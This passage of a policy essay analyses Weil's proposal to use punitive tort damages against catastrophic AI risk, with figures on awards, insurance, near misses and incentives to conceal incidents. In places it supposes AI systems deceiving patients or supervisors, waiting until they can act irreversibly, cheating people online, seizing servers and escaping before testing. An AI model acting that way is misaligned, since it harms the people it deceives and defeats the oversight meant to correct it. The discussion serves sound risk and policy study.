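Some people will object to giving $20 million to a patient with a $100,000 injury. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes sending part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. This wouldn't weaken the deterrent, because the company pays the same amount whoever receives it.

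The greatest practical difficulty is estimating *q*. Experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands, and if *q* in the earlier example were one in a thousand, the award would rise from $10 billion to $10 trillion. Weil would have experts testify for each side, using tests of what the model could do and how likely it was to do it. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed rule, under which damages multiply with each warning sign on a checklist. A checklist would leave juries less discretion, but Weil thinks Hanson's factors are arbitrary and often hard to answer with a simple yes or no.

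Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This is only partly convincing, because legislators did not have to agree on a number to pass SB 53, whereas in Weil's formula an estimate of *q* ten times too high makes the award ten times too high.

### Reducing the accidents but not the danger

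A developer that faces a $10 billion award can make the catastrophe less likely, as Weil hopes, or only the accident. Suppose it trains its system never to deceive patients in a clinical trial. This reduces *p* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but the system is just as likely to deceive people elsewhere, so *q* stays at one in a million. If the award also stays the same, the expected penalty falls from $100 million to $10 million, although the danger to everyone else hasn't changed.

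| | Chance of an accident | Award | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Fewer accidents, same award | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Fewer accidents, recalculated award | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Fewer still, recalculated award | 0.01% | $1 trillion, of which a company worth $500 billion can pay half | $50 million |

In every row, the expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million.

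Weil anticipates this problem and writes that a measure which reduces only the compensable harm would not reduce the expected punitive damages unless it eliminated that harm completely. He is right if juries recalculate the award for each system. But that would create strange incentives at trial. A lower *p* means a larger award, so the company would want to argue that its accident had been quite likely, while the injured patients would want to argue that it had been very unlikely.

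Recalculation also stops working before the accidents disappear, as the last row of the table shows. Shavell's problem returns once the award exceeds the company's assets, *y*. The company can pay the full award only if *p* is at least *qU* / *y*. For a company with $500 billion in assets, the chance of a near miss must be at least 0.02 percent.

The minimum *p* depends heavily on *U*. American regulators value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the lives of eight billion people would be worth $80 quadrillion. With *U* at that level, *p* would have to be at least 16 percent. Punitive damages could therefore more easily deter a company from risking a very large disaster than from risking extinction.

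Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Developers would then have to persuade an insurer that their model was safe enough, which would help if their own executives didn't take the risk seriously. But he told AXRP that insurance policies are currently usually capped at about $10 billion, and an insurer has no more reason than the developer to worry about damage above the cap. Geistfeld (2026) also warns, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance much more expensive.

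Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required operators of American nuclear reactors to carry insurance and has capped their liability for an accident, so the public bears the risk of any greater loss. Weil rejects this model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He thinks developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes because they are the ones who might find out how to avoid them.

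### Catastrophes without a smaller accident first

Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly if near misses are unlikely. A company that expects no accident before the catastrophe expects to pay no punitive damages, however large the award would be.

He doesn't think many near misses are necessary. In principle, if a statute has announced the penalty, the expectation of one near miss may be enough. Suppose the small accident and the catastrophe are independent events, and each has a constant probability per period, *p* for the accident and *q* for the catastrophe. The probability that the accident comes first is *p* / (*p* + *q*), which is 99.99 percent with the earlier figures. Even if the accident were only ten times as likely, it would come first about 91 percent of the time.

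But the failures may not be independent. A system that could deceive its supervisors might behave well until it was capable of doing something they couldn't reverse. Training it to avoid small failures could even make it better at waiting. There would then be few small accidents before the catastrophe.

Weil reasonably replies that some dangerous systems might cause smaller harms first. One might care only about finishing its present task, like the system in the clinical trial, and not mind being caught afterwards. Another might try to seize control too early. It could cheat people online to raise money and take over its server before someone shut it down. Even if one system would give no warning, similar ones might, and the company can't know in advance which it has built. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, so he was right that at least some dangerous failures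 happen first on a small scale.

The research on this is still weak. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape human control. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, but much of it came from artificial tests. The evidence on situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, leaned slightly negative. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so they predate the attack on Hugging Face.

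Uuk and colleagues also warn that the worst cases may leave no incident that anyone could detect, trace to its source or recover from. If so, liability would be weakest in those cases. They recommend reporting incidents after release but don't think this would be enough.

Danger could also appear suddenly during development. A company might train a model with far more computing power than the last one and find that it can do something no earlier model could. If the model escaped before anyone had tested it, there might have been no injured customers and no failures in earlier versions to warn of the danger. A lawsuit would also be slow. Garcia's took 15 months to settle, and a developer can release several models in that time.

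Unlike a court that needs an accident first, a regulator can act before such a training run. But a danger that surprises the developer would probably surprise the regulator as well, and a rule requiring tests for a particular ability is no use if nobody has thought of that ability. More general precautions would work better, such as isolating new models from the internet, increasing computing power in small steps, and stopping after each step to test. Slower scaling might also help, since smaller steps between models leave less room for a surprise. This is a better argument for Ellen's strategy than the claim that present harms resemble future ones, though it depends on lawsuits slowing companies down.

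### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe would be one overwhelming event, such as a superhuman system seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe would build up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. Together, these could weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

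Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly distinguishes between sudden and gradual loss of control. Chin also points out that first effects can lead to others. For example, AI might put huge numbers of people out of work, which might cause political instability.

If small harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, preventing present harms directly reduces that risk. This holds even if a fake nude picture and a rogue AI system have different technical causes, as long as widespread abuse makes people trust each other and their institutions less, and a society with less trust copes worse with an emergency. The benefits of lawsuits add up, even though each one may prevent only a tiny part of the damage.

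Courts can prevent only some of these harms, though. Hunt's complaint failed partly because damage to an economy or a culture was too general an injury. Weil says that tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, can't handle political disinformation or interference in elections. So the harms that spread most widely through society, and perhaps do most to weaken it, are among the hardest to sue over. Compensation also doesn't necessarily stop the damage from building up, because a company may pay each victim and carry on as before.

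If the risk is a single decisive event, a remedy for present harm reduces that risk only if it also changes something that could lead to the event. A court order requiring a company to monitor its AI agents properly might do this. An order to pay royalties probably wouldn't, unless it slowed the company down.

*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, by the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), is more optimistic about the overlap. It argues that action against present harms mostly helps against future ones, and vice versa. One example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A team trying to stop toxic replies can also learn how easily people manipulate the model, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and how much dangerous information it contains. Another example is government screening of models before release. A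 government might introduce screening to catch discrimination and then be able to use it against more serious harms.

They also think a first law makes later ones easier, because legislators can amend it when new dangers appear. The EU's ban on undressing systems supports this, since it would probably have taken much longer without an AI Act to amend. Conversely, fear of catastrophe may win support for AI rules from people who had little interest in privacy or discrimination.

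These are good arguments for the broad regulation that Tokson and colleagues propose, with oversight at every stage from design to changes after release. A lawsuit normally leads to one remedy against one company, such as a parental control or a payment. The paper supports a requirement to test models before release much better than it supports Ellen's preference for lawsuits.

Tokson and colleagues also see little reason to think that addressing one kind of risk will hinder addressing another. But politicians can use progress on one as an excuse to delay action on the other. The bills on known risks that Newsom had signed didn't conflict with SB 1047, but they made his veto easier to defend.

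### How much a shared cause is worth

If a present harm and a catastrophe share a cause, a remedy that reduces the cause also lowers the risk of catastrophe. To find how much the total risk falls, multiply the share of it that comes from the cause by the fraction by which the remedy reduces the cause. For example, if 20 percent of the risk comes from rushed testing and a court order halves rushed testing, the total risk falls by 10 percent.

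Nobody has measured either number for any real remedy, and both differ greatly between causes. Poor monitoring of agents contributes directly to several imaginable disasters. Sycophancy may share a cause with deception by more capable systems, but experiments testing this have had mixed results, so sycophancy's share could be close to zero.

The shares of risk attributed to each cause also don't have to add up to 100 percent. An agent might cause a disaster only if its test environment has a hole in it and nobody is monitoring the agent. Fixing either problem would prevent the disaster, so the whole risk from this route counts toward both causes. For the same reason, a remedy can work by fixing one problem that the disaster depends on, even if it leaves the company's other problems in place.

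The value of a 10 percent reduction depends on the size of the risk. If a $100 trillion catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the reduction is worth $10 million, less than a large lawsuit can cost. If the chance is 1 percent, it is worth $100 billion. People who think the risk is tiny should therefore judge a lawsuit almost entirely by what it does for present victims, while those who think the risk is large have reason to support even remedies that reduce it slightly, as long as the effort wouldn't achieve more elsewhere.

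These figures leave out substitution. A company that has to test more thoroughly may make up the time by doing less security work, or a less careful rival may release its model first. If 40 percent of the risk the remedy removed came back this way, the total reduction would be 6 percent instead of 10 percent.

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies normally respond to a rule by moving the risky activity to another country, passing it on to their customers, or dividing a product into parts that fall below a legal threshold. The working paper gives no figures for how often this happens, and its warning could apply to almost any regulation. But xAI did something similar when it removed turbines in Memphis and installed more in Southaven.

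Competition can also create a danger that no injured person could sue over. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases something harmful. No court would hold Meta responsible for that harm.

### Remedies that hide the warning signs

A remedy can also increase the risks it doesn't address. In the example of rushed testing, 80 percent of the risk came from other causes. If the court order raised the risk from those causes by 12.5 percent, it would cancel the benefit.

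This could happen if a company fixed only the failures that people can see. Small accidents do harm, but they also show engineers, regulators and the public that something is wrong. If a company trains its model not to lie in the situations that lead to lawsuits, it removes the evidence but may not remove the tendency to lie. Something similar happened with the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied, which safety training improved only in conversation. With fewer visible failures, the company might trust the model with more important work.

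Weil told AXRP that he worries about this and relates it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded for improving it. His formula partly protects against it by increasing damages for injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. But a jury would have to identify those injuries, which is hard to do from the outside.

Large penalties also give companies a reason to keep incidents quiet. Under Weil's proposal, a near miss could cost a company $10 billion if it became public. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a company that illegally failed to report the incident would risk one ten-thousandth of what it might save. A company could also settle privately. If it paid 100 injured patients $10 million each to stay silent, it would spend $1 billion and avoid a trial that might cost ten times as much.

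Avoiding tests wouldn't automatically lower the award, because Weil bases *N* on what the company knew or reasonably should have known. Concealment is harder to deal with. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell have argued that punitive damages should rise when wrongdoers often escape liability. If only half of all near misses came to light, the award in the example would have to be $20 billion instead of $10 billion. But a larger award would also give companies a stronger reason to hide near misses, which would further lower the chance of discovery.

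Aviation deals with this problem by being lenient. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Regulators learn about many dangerous situations this way, including ones in which nobody was hurt.

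A legislature couldn't both copy this for AI and adopt Weil's proposal, because full immunity for near misses would remove the penalty that the proposal depends on. It could compromise by halving the award for companies that report a near miss promptly and tripling it for those that hide one. A company facing a $10 billion award would then pay $5 billion if it reported the incident and $30 billion if someone else discovered it. If it cared only about the money, it would report whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above one in six.
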